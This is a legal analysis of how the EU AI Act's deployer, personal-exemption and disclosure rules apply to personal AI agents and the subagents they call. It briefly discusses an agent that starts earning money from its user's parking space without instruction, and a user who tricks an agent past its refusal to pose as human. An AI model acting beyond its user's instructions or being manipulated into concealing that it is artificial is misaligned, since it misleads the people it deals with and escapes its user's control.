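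A sensible court would read "economic benefit" as income from supplying goods or services to others, which would leave ordinary saving and investing within the exemption. A person who lives off the profits of an agent that trades all day does much the same thing as a professional trader, but still manages only their own money. The position would change if they traded for friends for a fee. Even without the exemption, few of a deployer's duties would apply to a trading agent.

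### Job applications and unpaid work

On one view, applying for a job is a professional activity because it is the first step in an occupation. The applicant wants an income, and the Commission includes "occupational" activities among professional ones. If Anna's agent produces a video in which an artificial version of her answers an employer's questions, the employer also has good reason to want to know that the video is artificial.

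The contrary view is stronger, because an applicant does not yet do the job, earns nothing from applying and may never be hired. The Commission's own example of homework supports this, since students also study partly to qualify for work. Advocate General Rantos took a similar approach in *Arce*, a case about a teenage basketball player whose parents signed a contract for coaching and career support. He advised the Court to treat the player as a consumer because the player was not yet a professional at the time, even though everyone hoped for a career. He accepted that the answer could differ under rules on jurisdiction, where courts also consider future purposes.

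Applying for salaried jobs is therefore probably a personal activity. A self-employed designer who uses an agent to find clients is acting professionally, even if no client replies, because looking for clients is part of running a freelance business.

Keeping a tennis club's accounts without pay may well be non-professional, but it is not clearly personal. The accounts belong to the club, and the treasurer writes to members about their subscriptions on its behalf. Lindqvist's parish work shows that an activity can have nothing to do with business and still fall outside private life.

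The treasurer could answer that tennis is a hobby and that the book-keeping is part of it. That is a good argument for six friends who share the cost of a court and have no formal club, but a weaker one for a registered association with 400 members. If the association decides to use the AI system, the association is probably the deployer. The European Commission does not regard employees who act under an organisation's instructions and control as separate deployers, and there is no obvious reason to treat a volunteer more harshly. The treasurer would then have no duties of their own because the club is the deployer, not because the exemption applies. The requirement that an activity be personal as well as non-professional also makes a difference here.

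### Whether hiring a nanny is personal

Anna's search for a nanny meets a private need but also affects someone else's livelihood. If the search is not purely personal and she counts as the user of a high-risk system, the candidates could have rights against her once the relevant rules apply.

Several points suggest that Anna acts professionally. She will become an employer, with a contract, wages and power over another person's working life. The nanny's work is plainly occupational, and the Commission's test covers anyone who is "involved" in an occupational activity. Candidates also need protection from an unfair ranking whether the employer is a nursery or a parent. Anna's search reaches well beyond her household, since her agent collects information about strangers looking for work. After *Ryneš*, she could not be confident that the household exemption in data protection law covered the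 agent's files on them.

The case for treating the search as personal is nevertheless better. The Commission's test concerns the activity of the person who uses the AI system. Anna gains no income from the search and carries on no trade. She wants someone to look after her children in her home, and it would be odd to treat that as professional for her merely because it is the nanny's profession. On that reasoning, a patient who used an agent to choose a dentist would also be acting professionally.

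Anna can be an employer under employment law without being a business. The exemption in Article 2(10) depends on whether her activity is professional, and its wording does not exclude household employers. If the legislators had wanted the recruitment rules to bind families, they could have said so. A court could still disagree if it gave more weight to the candidates' loss of rights.

Hiring a nanny is probably purely personal, but small changes in the facts could alter that. Childcare may allow Anna to go to work, but that connection alone is too remote to make the hiring professional, just as it would be if she bought a bus pass. The professional purpose is no longer negligible if the nanny will also answer the phone for Anna's online shop two mornings a week, or if Anna plans to look after other families' children for a fee and hires the nanny to help.

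### Status by task, account or person

Agents make mixed use more common. A standing agent has continuing access to its user's email, calendar and payment card, and it may switch between private and work matters many times an hour. In one message, Anna might ask it to reschedule her dentist appointment and send a quotation to a client. The law could determine her status by person, by account or by task.

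The Act and the case law do not support classifying each person as either a personal or a professional user, although that would be the simplest test. The CJEU accepted in *Gruber* that the same person can be a consumer in some transactions and a business in others. Advocate General Bobek added in his opinion in *Schrems* that both can happen on the same day, for instance when a lawyer who specialises in consumer law buys something for private purposes. Under a per-person test, everyone with a job would either lose the exemption for all their uses of AI or keep it for all of them, including those at work.

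Judging use by account has more support in consumer law. In both *Gruber* and *Schrems*, the court looked at the contract, and an agent subscription is a contract. Bobek imagined a woman who opens an email account for private use and ten years later uses it only for business. He thought such a change could affect her status in exceptional cases. Under this approach, Anna would have one status for everything she does through her agent account, and it would change only if the overall balance of use changed.

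But the reasons for looking at the contract as a whole do not apply here. The Court in *Gruber* wanted to avoid sending one contractual dispute to several courts, and to let a company know in advance where a customer could sue it. Neither concern arises under the AI Act's exemption. The exemption applies to people who use AI "in the course of" an activity, and one subscription can serve many activities. Judging a whole account by its main use would also give poor results. Anna's dinner reservation would become professional if most of her other requests were for work, and a deepfake advertisement for her shop would escape disclosure if most of her other requests were private.

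The task is therefore the best starting point, but some tasks have to be judged together. If Anna's agent sells one item a week for a year, each sale on its own looks like the occasional sale of a private individual, but the sales together show a regular economic benefit. A court should first ask which activity a task belongs to and then whether that activity is purely personal. The dentist's appointment belongs to Anna's private life, the quotation to her business, and each bicycle sale to the series of sales.

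A single task can serve both a professional and a personal activity, as when Anna asks her agent to book one hotel for a conference and the family weekend that follows. The *Gruber* test is useful for individual tasks like this. The conference is not a negligible part of the booking, so the task is not purely personal. If she answers one work email during a family holiday, the holiday booking remains personal and the email is a separate task.

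Neither Article 2(10) nor Article 3(4) specifies who must prove that an activity is personal. In *Gruber*, the court put the burden on the person claiming consumer protection, but that dispute was between parties to a contract. An authority that wanted to fine Anna might have to prove that she acted professionally. Either way, her position would be easier to establish if her agent kept separate records for work and private tasks. Separate accounts would also be useful evidence, though the account she used should not decide her status.

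Appearances should count for less under the AI Act than they did in *Gruber*, where the Court held that people can lose consumer protection if they give the other party the impression that they are acting for business, for example by using business stationery. That rule protected a seller who had relied in good faith on the customer's conduct. Under the AI Act, the actual purpose of the activity should prevail. An agent with access to two mailboxes could easily send a message about a family dinner from Anna's work address by mistake, but the activity should still count as personal.

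If Anna's employer tells her to use an agent for her work, the employer is the deployer. But Anna, like many employees, could use her own agent at work without telling anyone. Her activity would still be occupational, so she could not claim the exemption. The European Commission's rule that employees are not separate deployers covers those who act under their employer's instructions and control, and Anna would have no instructions about using the agent. She might therefore be a deployer in her own right, although an authority could also hold the employer responsible for work that it accepted and used.

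### When an agent starts to earn money

An agent may also turn a personal activity into a professional one without a new instruction from its user. Suppose Anna tells her agent to keep her household costs down. While she is away, it rents out her parking space to a commuter for a day. The commuter wants the space again, and soon the agent is renting it out every weekday, advertising it with an AI-generated picture and paying the income into her account.

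The Commission's test does not mention intention. Anna regularly gains an economic benefit, so on a literal reading she has become a professional. This reading makes some sense, because she keeps the money and the people who see the advertisement are in the same position whether or not she planned the business. *Schrems* also shows that the purpose for which someone first signs up for a digital service does not permanently fix their status.

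Anna would object that she never took up an activity. The Act refers to a person who uses AI in the course of an activity, which suggests something the person has chosen to do. It would be harsh to hold her to a professional's duties for a business she did not know existed, particularly if a breach could lead to a fine. Bobek's opinion in *Schrems* offers some support, because he wanted courts to start from a contract's original purpose and depart from it only where the facts clearly showed a change.

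Whether Anna knows about the payments is a reasonable test. Once she sees them and lets the agent continue, she has accepted the activity as her own, and her silence should have the same effect as an instruction. Before that, a court could treat her use as personal unless she had given the agent an instruction so broad that regular income was the obvious result, such as to earn as much as possible. The court would also have to ask what she ought to have noticed, because she should not be able to keep the exemption by ignoring her bank statements.

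The change should apply only to later uses. Under Article 50(5), a deployer must disclose a deepfake by the time people are first exposed to it, and Anna cannot know on the first day that a single letting will become a series. If the activity becomes regular in March, an unlabelled picture from January should not become unlawful as a result. But if the picture is still online in April, new viewers will first see it after Anna has become a professional, so it would be safer for her to label it.

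## Who uses a subagent "under its authority"

When Anna's agent uses a subagent, the deployer of that second AI system could be Anna, the agent platform, the subagent company or the business she is dealing with. The personal exemption applies only if Anna is the deployer.

The answer depends on what it means to use a system "under its authority", the phrase in Article 3(4) that the Act leaves undefined.

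### What authority means

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) define authority over an AI system as assuming responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is actually used. The Commission repeated this definition in paragraph 12 of its July 2026 guidelines and added that how a system is used includes how its outputs are used. It also added that deployers do not necessarily need technical control over the system, as long as they decide for what purposes and how to use it. This can be the case in decentralised workflows and corporate groups.

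This test explains why the supermarket chain with the CV-sorting tool is a deployer. The chain may not have access to the software firm's servers or know how the tool works internally, but it decides whether to use the tool for hiring, which vacancies to use it for and what to do with the results.

The word "responsibility" could make the definition circular. If it meant legal liability, it would depend on the same deployer's duties that the definition is meant to assign. The Commission's reference to purposes and manner avoids this by tying responsibility to decisions that someone actually makes.

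The German version of the Act also refers to responsibility. In the copy published by the German media regulator Medienanstalt RLP (2025), a deployer uses an AI system "in eigener Verantwortung" (on its own responsibility). Yesiltuna (2026), who compared several language versions, notes that all 24 are equally authentic, so a court cannot simply prefer the English word. The Dutch term for deployer means roughly "the one responsible for use" and copies the structure of the Dutch term for a data controller. Under the GDPR, a controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which is close to the Commission's test.

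If responsibility follows decisions, a contract cannot settle who the deployer is. An agent platform may state in its terms of service that users are responsible for everything their agents do, but that does not show who decided to use a particular subagent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how software providers in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, and warns that this can undermine risk management when the people responsible lack practical control.

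In *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), the Italian lawyer Fabiano interprets authority as the power to decide whether, when and how to use a system, including the power to set limits and policies for its use. Under this interpretation, people who only interact with a system that someone else controls do not have authority over it.

The definition also requires the deployer to be "using" the system. According to Yesiltuna, the Council's draft covered anyone "under whose authority the system is used". That wording would more easily have covered a person who lets others use a system without using it personally. The difference may be small in practice, because the European Commission interprets "use" broadly. Under its 2025 guidelines, use can include integrating an AI system into one's own services and processes, even as part of a more complex system.

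### Commissioning a result

People can benefit from an AI system without having authority over it. Paragraph 14 of the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines gives the example of a company that commissions an advertisement from an agency. The company is not a deployer if it makes no decisions and has no control over whether and how the agency uses AI. But a company that brings in contractors or freelancers to help operate an AI system remains the deployer if they act on its behalf and under its responsibility and control.

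A dairy that asks an agency for a 30-second yoghurt advertisement by Friday is only a client. If the dairy also tells the agency to use a particular video generator, approves the prompts and chooses among the results, it is probably a deployer. The agency operates the system in both cases, so who operates it does not decide whether the dairy is a deployer.

The answer is less clear if the dairy knows about the agency's use of AI and does not object. The dairy should normally remain a client, because knowing about a decision is different from making it. The agency could reply that the dairy had a contractual right to forbid AI and chose not to exercise it. That argument is stronger if the agency asked for permission and the dairy gave it.

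The example is harder to apply to agents because it depends on people at the agency deciding whether to use AI. When one agent delegates a task to another, there may be no human decision at that moment. A court would have to look for an earlier one, such as the user's instruction, the platform's configuration of the agent or the subagent company's decision to offer its service.

### Three relations between a personal agent and a subagent

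The European Commission has not yet explained who deploys a subagent. According to its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), separate guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain are in preparation. They will deal with Article 25, which mainly concerns when other parties take on a provider's obligations, so they may not answer this question either. Until guidance is clearer, it helps to distinguish between a component of the platform's product, an outside service that the personal agent uses as a tool, and an agent belonging to the other party.

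#### A component of the platform's product

An agent platform may build its product from several agents. One might plan the task, another speak on the phone and a third check the calendar. Anna sees a single product under the platform's name.

Anna decides that the product should phone a restaurant, but the platform has decided how the product's parts work together, which is part of designing it. She does not use the speaking agent separately, so she is the deployer of the whole product and the platform is its provider.

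A platform that buys the speaking agent from another company and builds it into a product for other people is acting as a provider, rather than using the agent. Use can include integration into a more complex system, but the Commission refers to integration into the services and processes of the person using the system, as when a bank connects a fraud-detection system to its own payment operations. If building a component into a product for others also counted as use, most companies that assemble AI products would be deployers of every AI system inside them.

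The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Commission's draft high-risk guidelines discuss modular systems in which several components together influence a decision. Those guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk, so they do not establish who deploys its components.

#### An outside service hired as a tool

The recruitment subagent in Anna's search for a nanny is a separate product from the platform's. The purpose comes from Anna's side, because the subagent ranks candidates for her vacancy. Both sides make decisions about how it is used. Anna or her agent chooses the criteria and what to do with the list, and the subagent company designed the ranking method. As with the supermarket chain, the caller can have authority without technical control. The deployer is therefore normally on the calling side, provided that someone there decided to use the subagent.

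The answer changes if the company sells a finished result. Suppose a recruitment agency promises a shortlist within an hour without specifying how it will produce one. Anna's agent orders a shortlist, and the agency runs the applications through its own AI system. This closely resembles the advertising example, so the agency is the deployer and Anna is its client.

The two kinds of company can be hard to tell apart, because Anna's agent may contact both through the same sort of software interface. The European Commission accepts that a company can supply an AI system by giving access through an interface, but a company can also deliver finished work that way. Better clues are whether the company advertises an AI system or a recruitment service, and whether customers can adjust how the ranking works. A company that lets customers set the weight of each criterion is probably supplying a system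 for them to use.

#### The other party's own agent

The insurer that gives Anna a quote chose to sell through an agent and decides what the agent asks and how it calculates prices, so the insurer is that agent's deployer. Anna's agent provides information and receives an answer, much as Anna could do herself on the insurer's website.

*Who is a deployer within the meaning of the European AI Regulation?*, a commentary on the Swiss legal website cdbf.ch, supports this reading. It distinguishes using an AI system from merely enjoying its results. A bank's customer can ask a chatbot questions, but the bank controls how the chatbot responds, so the bank is likely the deployer.

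Anna does not gain authority over the insurer's agent by influencing it. Suppose her agent persuades it to offer a discount it should have refused. She has affected the output, but the insurer still runs its agent to sell insurance and can change or withdraw that agent.

Yesiltuna reports that a committee of the European Parliament proposed a separate category of "end recipients" during the negotiations on the Act. It would have covered people in a position like Anna's, such as patients, as distinct from the doctors who use a system. The final Act has no such category, so Anna is only an affected person in relation to the insurer's agent.

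Some agents are harder to classify, such as a travel site's booking agent that searches for rooms on Anna's instructions but earns commission from hotels. If the site decides which hotels to promote and runs the agent to sell rooms, the agent belongs to the other party, even if it is presented as Anna's helper. If the agent applies her criteria and returns every match, it is closer to a hired tool. Many of the agents that personal agents encounter will probably belong to the other party, because businesses often run agents to sell their own goods and services.

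### The deployers in Anna's three tasks

The table shows how these distinctions apply to Anna's tasks, assuming that her search for a nanny is purely personal and that she knew about the recruitment subagent and agreed to its use. In all three tasks, Anna is also the deployer of her own personal agent.

| Task | Relation | Who decides purpose and manner | Probable deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a table | No outside subagent; any speaking agent is a component | Anna, within the limits of the product | Anna, who is exempt |
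| Getting a life insurance quote | The other party's own agent | The insurer | The insurer |
| Ranking nannies | An outside service hired as a tool | Anna, although the subagent company designed the ranking method | Anna, who is exempt |

On these answers, the restaurant and nanny search cases have no professional deployer, so it matters whether the agent platform is also a deployer.

### The argument that the platform is a deployer

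An agent platform does much more than sell a piece of software and leave its customers to use it. It stays involved in every task, which gives rise to the following argument:

1. A person or body has authority over an AI system if it decides for what purposes and how to use the system.
2. The agent platform takes such decisions, because it hosts the agent, picks the subagents and sets limits that the user cannot lift.
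3. Two parties can have authority over the same use, so Anna's authority does not exclude the platform's.
4. The platform acts professionally, so the personal exemption does not cover it.

If all of this is correct, the platform is a deployer even when Anna uses her agent for purely personal purposes. The fourth premise is easy to accept for a commercial platform.

The third premise is plausible but uncertain. A company can be both the provider and a deployer of the same system, and the European Commission adds that this remains true when other deployers also use it. In that example, however, the company and its customers each use the system for themselves, so no single use has two deployers. The AI Act also has no equivalent for deployers of the GDPR's express rule on joint controllers. Still, the definition of deployer does not limit each use to one deployer, so a court could accept joint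 authority.

The first premise follows the Commission's test, but that test requires decisions about both the purposes and the manner of use. Hosting does little to meet it. The Commission states that a deployer can have authority without technical control, but it does not follow that technical control is enough to create authority.

The second premise is therefore the most important. The Swiss commentary gives it some support, because the platform controls how Anna's agent responds, as the bank controls its chatbot. The platform also sets the limits and policies that Fabiano associates with authority. It may cap what Anna's agent spends, or allow it to contact only approved subagents. Anna has to accept those rules or stop using the agent.

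One reply is that providers always shape how people use their systems. The firm that provides the supermarket's CV-sorting tool may host it, choose the underlying model and prevent customers from ranking applicants by age. The supermarket cannot change any of this, but that does not make the firm a deployer when the supermarket uses the tool to recruit. If it did, almost every provider of an online AI system would also be a deployer, and the Act's distinction between the two roles would matter little except for software that customers run themselves.

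The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines are consistent with this reply. The Commission describes a company that offers an AI application, such as an agent, under its own name to consumers who use it directly. It calls the company a provider and does not suggest that it is also a deployer. This is only modest support, since the passage is about providers' duties.

The personal exemption also makes it harder to argue that the platform has all the authority and Anna has none. The exemption would serve little purpose for online services if private users never had authority over them. The Commission treats students who use AI for homework as needing the exemption, even though they often use a chatbot that a company hosts. Fabiano also includes personal assistants for daily tasks among the exempt uses. The platform could still be a second deployer in these cases.

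The comparison with the bank is also imperfect. The bank runs its chatbot to serve its own customers, so it decides both the purpose and the manner of use. The agent platform did not choose the purpose here, which is Anna's dinner out on Friday. When the agent phones the restaurant, the European Commission expects it to disclose whom it is acting for, in this case Anna.

Supporters of the argument could answer that a platform's involvement goes beyond design. When it selects a recruitment subagent for Anna's search, it seems to take part in that search, as a taxi firm takes part in a journey by choosing the vehicle and the route. Its role looks less like that of a car manufacturer, which affects every journey by fitting a speed limiter but takes no part in them.

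That answer is good if the platform's staff choose the subagent for an individual task, but less convincing if software selects it under general rules written in advance. Similarly, the manufacturer of a satellite navigation system does not decide where the driver goes, even though the system picks a route for each journey.

The better view is that a platform becomes a deployer when it uses an AI system for its own purposes, not merely by hosting, selecting subagents and setting limits. Suppose Anna's platform adds a subagent to analyse the voices of restaurant staff during calls, so that the platform can sell the findings to a market research firm. Anna did not ask for the analysis and gains nothing from it. The platform decides why and how to use that subagent, so the platform is its deployer, while Anna remains the deployer of the agent that books her table.

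Commission payments are a less clear case. If the platform recommends a recruitment subagent that pays it a fee, but Anna can choose another, the platform has a financial interest in her decision but does not make it. If it sends every search to the paying company even when Anna asks for a different one, it overrides her choice and uses the subagent partly to earn fees. A court could then reasonably treat the platform as a deployer of the subagent, alone or together with Anna.

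A party's ability to prevent harm does not replace the test of authority. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the roles and responsibilities for each prohibition proportionately, taking into account who in the value chain is best placed to adopt safeguards. A platform is clearly better able than Anna to check subagents, but this principle concerns what providers and deployers must do to avoid prohibited practices. Whether a platform should take over duties that its users lack is a separate question.

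### A subagent the user has never heard of

In the table, Anna knew about the recruitment subagent. Suppose instead that she tells her agent to find a good nanny and then goes to work. The agent discovers the subagent, sends it the applications and shows her a ranked list that evening. She does not know the subagent exists.

The personal agent selected the subagent but cannot be its deployer, because the Act defines a deployer as a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body. A court would have to attribute the choice to Anna or one of the companies, or accept that the subagent has no deployer.

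The use of the subagent is arguably Anna's. She set the purpose and left her agent to find the means. The Commission accepts that a deployer can lack technical control and that authority can exist in a decentralised workflow. A company is still a deployer when its managers tell a department to fill a vacancy and let the staff choose the software. Anna also decides whom to interview, and the manner of use includes how outputs are used.

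The case against saying that Anna uses the subagent under her authority is stronger. She decided to use an AI agent, but not to have another company's AI system rank the candidates. For the subagent, she resembles the client who lets the advertising agency decide whether and how to use AI. The comparison with the department is weak because staff act under their company's instructions and control, whereas Anna's agent also follows rules that the platform wrote.

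Using the list does not by itself make her a deployer. The European Commission does not regard people who merely receive AI-generated content as deployers if they have no authority over the use of the system to generate it. The outputs matter when someone has also decided to use the system.

Anna may have ticked a box that allows her agent to use "any tools and services". Taken literally, her consent would make her the deployer of any AI system the agent finds online. A court should give this consent weight only for subagents she could reasonably expect. She might expect a travel search tool when she asks for a hotel, but perhaps not an outside system that scores people when she asks for help finding a nanny.

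If Anna is not the deployer, the platform's role depends partly on how the agent found the subagent. A platform that keeps a catalogue of approved subagents has decided to make them available to its users. That alone does not show the platform uses them for its own purposes. A contract that reserves nanny searches for one recruitment company would be stronger evidence that it does.

A catalogue can also turn an outside service into something like a component of the platform's product. If the platform advertises help with hiring as a feature of its own product, and the recruitment subagent provides that feature in the background, Anna is using one product. She can be its deployer without knowing its parts. Her ignorance matters more when the agent brings in a separate service that isn't part of the advertised product.

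If the agent found the subagent on the open web, neither Anna nor the platform selected it. The subagent company is a plausible deployer, because it decided to accept applications from unknown callers and return rankings. The company would reply that it only supplies an AI system for others to use. If a court accepted this argument and also found that neither Anna nor the platform had authority, the ranking would have no deployer.

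That outcome would be awkward, but the definition's wording does not rule it out. Legal scholars, including Gardhouse and colleagues, think the Act's fixed roles are difficult to apply to agents, and this case shows why, since none of the people involved chose the subagent.

Telling the user about a subagent would make it clearer who is using it. The European Commission expects agents to disclose themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting, including when they rely on other AI systems' outputs. If Anna's agent also named the recruitment subagent before sending the applications, and she approved, she would have decided to use it. If it told her only afterwards, that should not change her position for the first ranking, but she would be the deployer if she asked for a second ranking.

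This gives platforms an incentive to ask for confirmation. Anna's approval makes it more likely that she, rather than the platform, is the deployer, in which case the exemption frees her from the deployer's duties. A court should therefore check that the choice was real. A pop-up that names an unfamiliar company and offers only an "OK" button is little evidence of who decided to use that company's system.

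### Why instruction rankings do not settle authority

Companies that develop AI models publish rules about whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave and tells them to follow a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the chain as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI's rules come first, followed by those of developers, who build products on its models, and then those of users.

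An earlier version, from February 2025, also dealt with material from outside that chain. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of that version by the blogger Zvi, lists untrusted text at the bottom, below platform, developer and user instructions and the default guidelines. A subagent's answer would probably belong there if it reached the model as tool output. The model could use the information in the answer but would not have to obey any instructions in it.

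Anthropic sets similar rules for its model Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It names three "principals" whose instructions Claude takes into account: Anthropic, the operators that build products on its models, and end users. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) call this the principal hierarchy. Under the constitution, when Claude directs its own subagents, it acts towards them as an operator or user. It treats the results they return as information and has no duty to follow instructions in them.

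If the agent platform built Anna's agent on one of these models, the model developer's rules would rank first, the platform's second and Anna's third. Anna would still have authority over much of what the agent does, because the ranking matters only when instructions conflict, and most of hers don't conflict with the developer's or the platform's. Similarly, a car hire company can forbid its customers to take a car abroad, but they still decide where to drive within the country.

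Priority would make little sense as the legal test for who is a deployer, because the Act treats model providers, system providers and deployers separately. Under that test, the model developer would have the strongest claim to be the deployer of every product built on its model, ahead of the insurer that uses such a product to sell policies and the supermarket that uses one to hire staff. Companies could also change who was a deployer by rewriting their own documents.

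Anthropic uses "user" to describe a position in a conversation, so one AI system can be the user of another. Under the Act, only a person or body can be a deployer. When Claude instructs a subagent, the constitution helps explain how the two should interact, but a court must still determine who decided to use the subagent.

Often the instructions leave that question open. OpenAI expects its models to fill in missing details when they act as agents, while carefully controlling real-world effects. If Anna asks for a nanny and no instruction mentions recruitment subagents, her agent may choose one, and there are no conflicting instructions to rank.

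The rankings can still provide evidence. Suppose the platform has secretly instructed Anna's agent to send every nanny search to a partner company, and Anna asks the agent to use a different company. The agent follows the platform's instruction because it ranks higher than Anna's. The instruction shows that the platform chose the subagent, and the ranking shows that Anna could not change that choice.

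## What the agent platform and the subagent companies owe

The agent platform is the provider of Anna's personal agent, regardless of who deploys the AI systems in her three tasks, and it has a provider's duties even though she is a private user. A subagent company that supplies its subagent to others is also a provider. The insurer is a provider too if it developed its own agent and put it into service for its own use.

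Until December 2027, most of these companies' obligations under the Act come from Article 50. The Commission's guidelines on that article appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November 2026, according to *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, which ends the doubt about whether the guidelines were formally adopted.

### What an agent has to disclose

Article 50(1) covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. In paragraph 30 of the July text, the European Commission describes interaction as a two-way exchange, which the AI system may start and which can be as short as one question and one answer. The exchange is direct if the system itself deals with the person, usually in real time or close to it. If an employee uses an AI tool to draft a reply, checks it and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee, so Article 50(1) does not cover the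 tool. A system that deals with the customer itself is still covered, even if a human could step in.

Paragraph 31 deals with agents. The Commission mentions agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate contracts and buy things, and it expects providers to design them as follows:

- The agent discloses that it is artificial.
- It also discloses the person on whose behalf it is acting.
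- This includes cases where the agent works with other agents that deal with people directly.
- If the provider cannot reliably tell in advance whether the agent will meet people, the agent discloses itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.
- The agent discloses itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result.

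The rule about likely contact affects personal agents most. When Anna's agent writes to a shop's general email address, it cannot determine whether a clerk or a piece of software will read the message. If it waited to identify a human, it would often disclose too late, because Article 50(5) requires the information by the first interaction. The platform therefore has to make disclosure the default, but it can omit disclosure where the agent is unlikely to reach a human, for example when it queries a railway's timetable database.

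### The restaurant call

The restaurant call clearly falls under Article 50(1). The agent starts a two-way conversation with a member of staff, and it makes no difference that she answers on behalf of a business.

The agent has to say at the start that it is an AI system. "This is an AI system calling to book a table for Anna" would be enough. "Hello, this is Anna's assistant" is not, because the European Commission regards a generic reference to an "assistant" as ambiguous. A distinctive tone before the agent speaks is not enough by itself, and a notice in the platform's terms of service is not enough because the restaurant's staff have no reason to read it.

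One clear notice is normally enough for a short call. But the agent must also answer truthfully if the employee asks whether it is a machine, and explain again if she seems confused. If she passes the phone to her manager, the agent should repeat the notice, since he did not hear it.

The platform could try to rely on the exception for cases where people are obviously dealing with an AI. The Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. It also points out that people who know AI agents exist may still fail to recognise one. A mechanical voice would help the platform's case, but a natural one makes the exception almost impossible to use. The platform also cannot assume that whoever answers knows much about AI, because restaurants employ all sorts of people.

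Suppose Anna tells her agent to pretend to be human because restaurants keep hanging up on it. Article 50(1) puts no duty on her, so she doesn't breach it by asking. But the platform would breach its own duty if it let users switch off the notice that the caller is an AI, so the agent should refuse. If Anna got round the refusal with an elaborate trick, the platform could argue that it had still met its duty, because the duty concerns how the agent is designed. That argument would be weak if the trick was well known and the platform had done nothing about it.

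### Whether the agent must name its user

Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system, not that the agent say whom it is acting for. The European Commission adds this second disclosure because it wants people to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does.

There is a good practical case for having an agent disclose whom it represents. Jones Walker points out that people can't learn from an AI label who is responsible for the content or what to do if it is wrong. A restaurant that holds a table for "an AI" has nobody to contact if no guests arrive. Recital 132, which explains Article 50, also refers to impersonation and deception, and an agent that truthfully says it is an AI system could still deceive people about whom it represents.

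The legal case is weaker. The legislators specified what people must be told under Article 50(1), and the user's identity is not part of it. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and a court should be reluctant to base such a fine on a duty the article does not contain. Requiring agents to name their users would also reduce those users' privacy. Anna can phone a clinic herself and ask what a test costs without giving her name. If her agent had to name her, she would lose that anonymity merely because she used an agent.

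A court would therefore probably hold that Article 50(1) does not require the agent to name its user. A platform that ignored the Commission's guidelines would still risk a dispute with the authorities, who must take them into account. The sensible course is to name the user when the agent makes a booking or a contract, because the other side needs a name anyway. For an anonymous enquiry, the agent could say that it is calling on behalf of a private customer. That might satisfy the Commission, which does not specify how precisely the agent must identify the person.

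The other party may also want proof of the agent's identity and authorisations. The Commission suggests the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an official app for storing electronic credentials, which could hold an attestation of both. This would be more useful for written contacts than for phone calls, where staff have no easy way to check it.

### Chains of agents and calls between machines

In Anna's first task, the platform's own product makes the call. Suppose instead that her agent cannot speak and uses a calling agent from another company. The calling agent deals with the restaurant's staff, so its provider clearly has the duty to disclose under Article 50(1). The European Commission considers that this duty also extends to an agent that works with others in this way. That view is harder to reconcile with the word "directly" in the Article, because the platform's agent never speaks to anyone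 at the restaurant.

The Commission's reading makes more sense if each company is responsible for its own part of the chain. The calling agent cannot say it is acting for Anna unless her agent passes that information on, so the platform should build its agent to do so, and the calling company should build its agent to disclose it. If the calling agent conceals that it is artificial, the calling company is in breach. The platform's position is less certain, but it would be hard to defend if the platform routinely sent calls to a company whose agents it knew posed as humans.

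A calling company outside the EU might have no obligations. The Commission considers that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider under Article 50 if the provider has not supplied its system there. A Canadian company whose calling agent accepts Portuguese phone numbers could hardly argue that a call to Lisbon was unforeseeable. A Canadian company that offers text analysis to Canadian businesses has a better argument if Anna's agent finds its service on the open web.

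Article 50(1) may not apply when no human takes part. Paragraph 30 excludes "backend machine-to-machine calls" between AI systems, including agents, if their outputs are not intended to reach a person. If Anna's agent asks a hotel's agent whether the hotel has a room and discards the answer because the hotel is full, neither agent has to disclose that it is an AI.

The life insurance quote is a harder case because the insurer intends it to reach Anna, so the exclusion, read literally, does not cover the exchange. But the insurer's agent still does not interact with her directly. It sends its answer to her agent, which decides how to present it. In the Commission's example of indirect contact, another person passes on an AI system's output, and there is no obvious reason to treat an agent that does the same differently. On balance, the insurer has no duty under Article 50(1) towards a customer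 whom its agent reaches only through her own agent.

Few insurers could rely on this in practice. An insurer's agent would often be open to people as well as to other agents, and it may be unable to tell whether a person or an agent is typing. It should then disclose that it is an AI every time, which takes only a line of text. The Commission also lists insurance among the contexts where AI systems are more likely to mislead people, so a single notice may not be enough when the agent talks to a human customer.

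When Anna's agent reports the quote, it should also disclose to her that it is an AI, which she already knows. Read literally, the disclosure requirement does not oblige the agent to tell her that an AI system calculated the price, although a careful platform would design it to do so.

Article 50(1) protects the nanny candidates less. If the recruitment subagent only receives their applications and returns a ranking, it does not interact with them, so the article does not require that they be told an AI system ranked them. If it emails a candidate to ask about a gap in her work history, it must disclose that it is an AI. The Commission gives the example of an email with an AI label at the top.

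### Marking what agents produce

The marking duty in Article 50(2) covers AI systems that generate images, video, audio or text, and the transition period for older systems has ended. The platform therefore has to mark the emails and pictures that Anna's agent generates, no matter how long the agent has been on the market.

As the article is worded, the agent's voice on the phone also needs a mark because it is synthetic audio. A mark hidden in the sound may not survive a phone line, but the Act requires the marking to be robust only as far as is technically feasible.

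The marking requirement has an exception for systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user provides. If Anna writes an email and her agent corrects the spelling, the platform does not have to ensure that the email carries a mark. If she types "tell the plumber I can't do Tuesday" and the agent composes the message, the exception probably does not apply.

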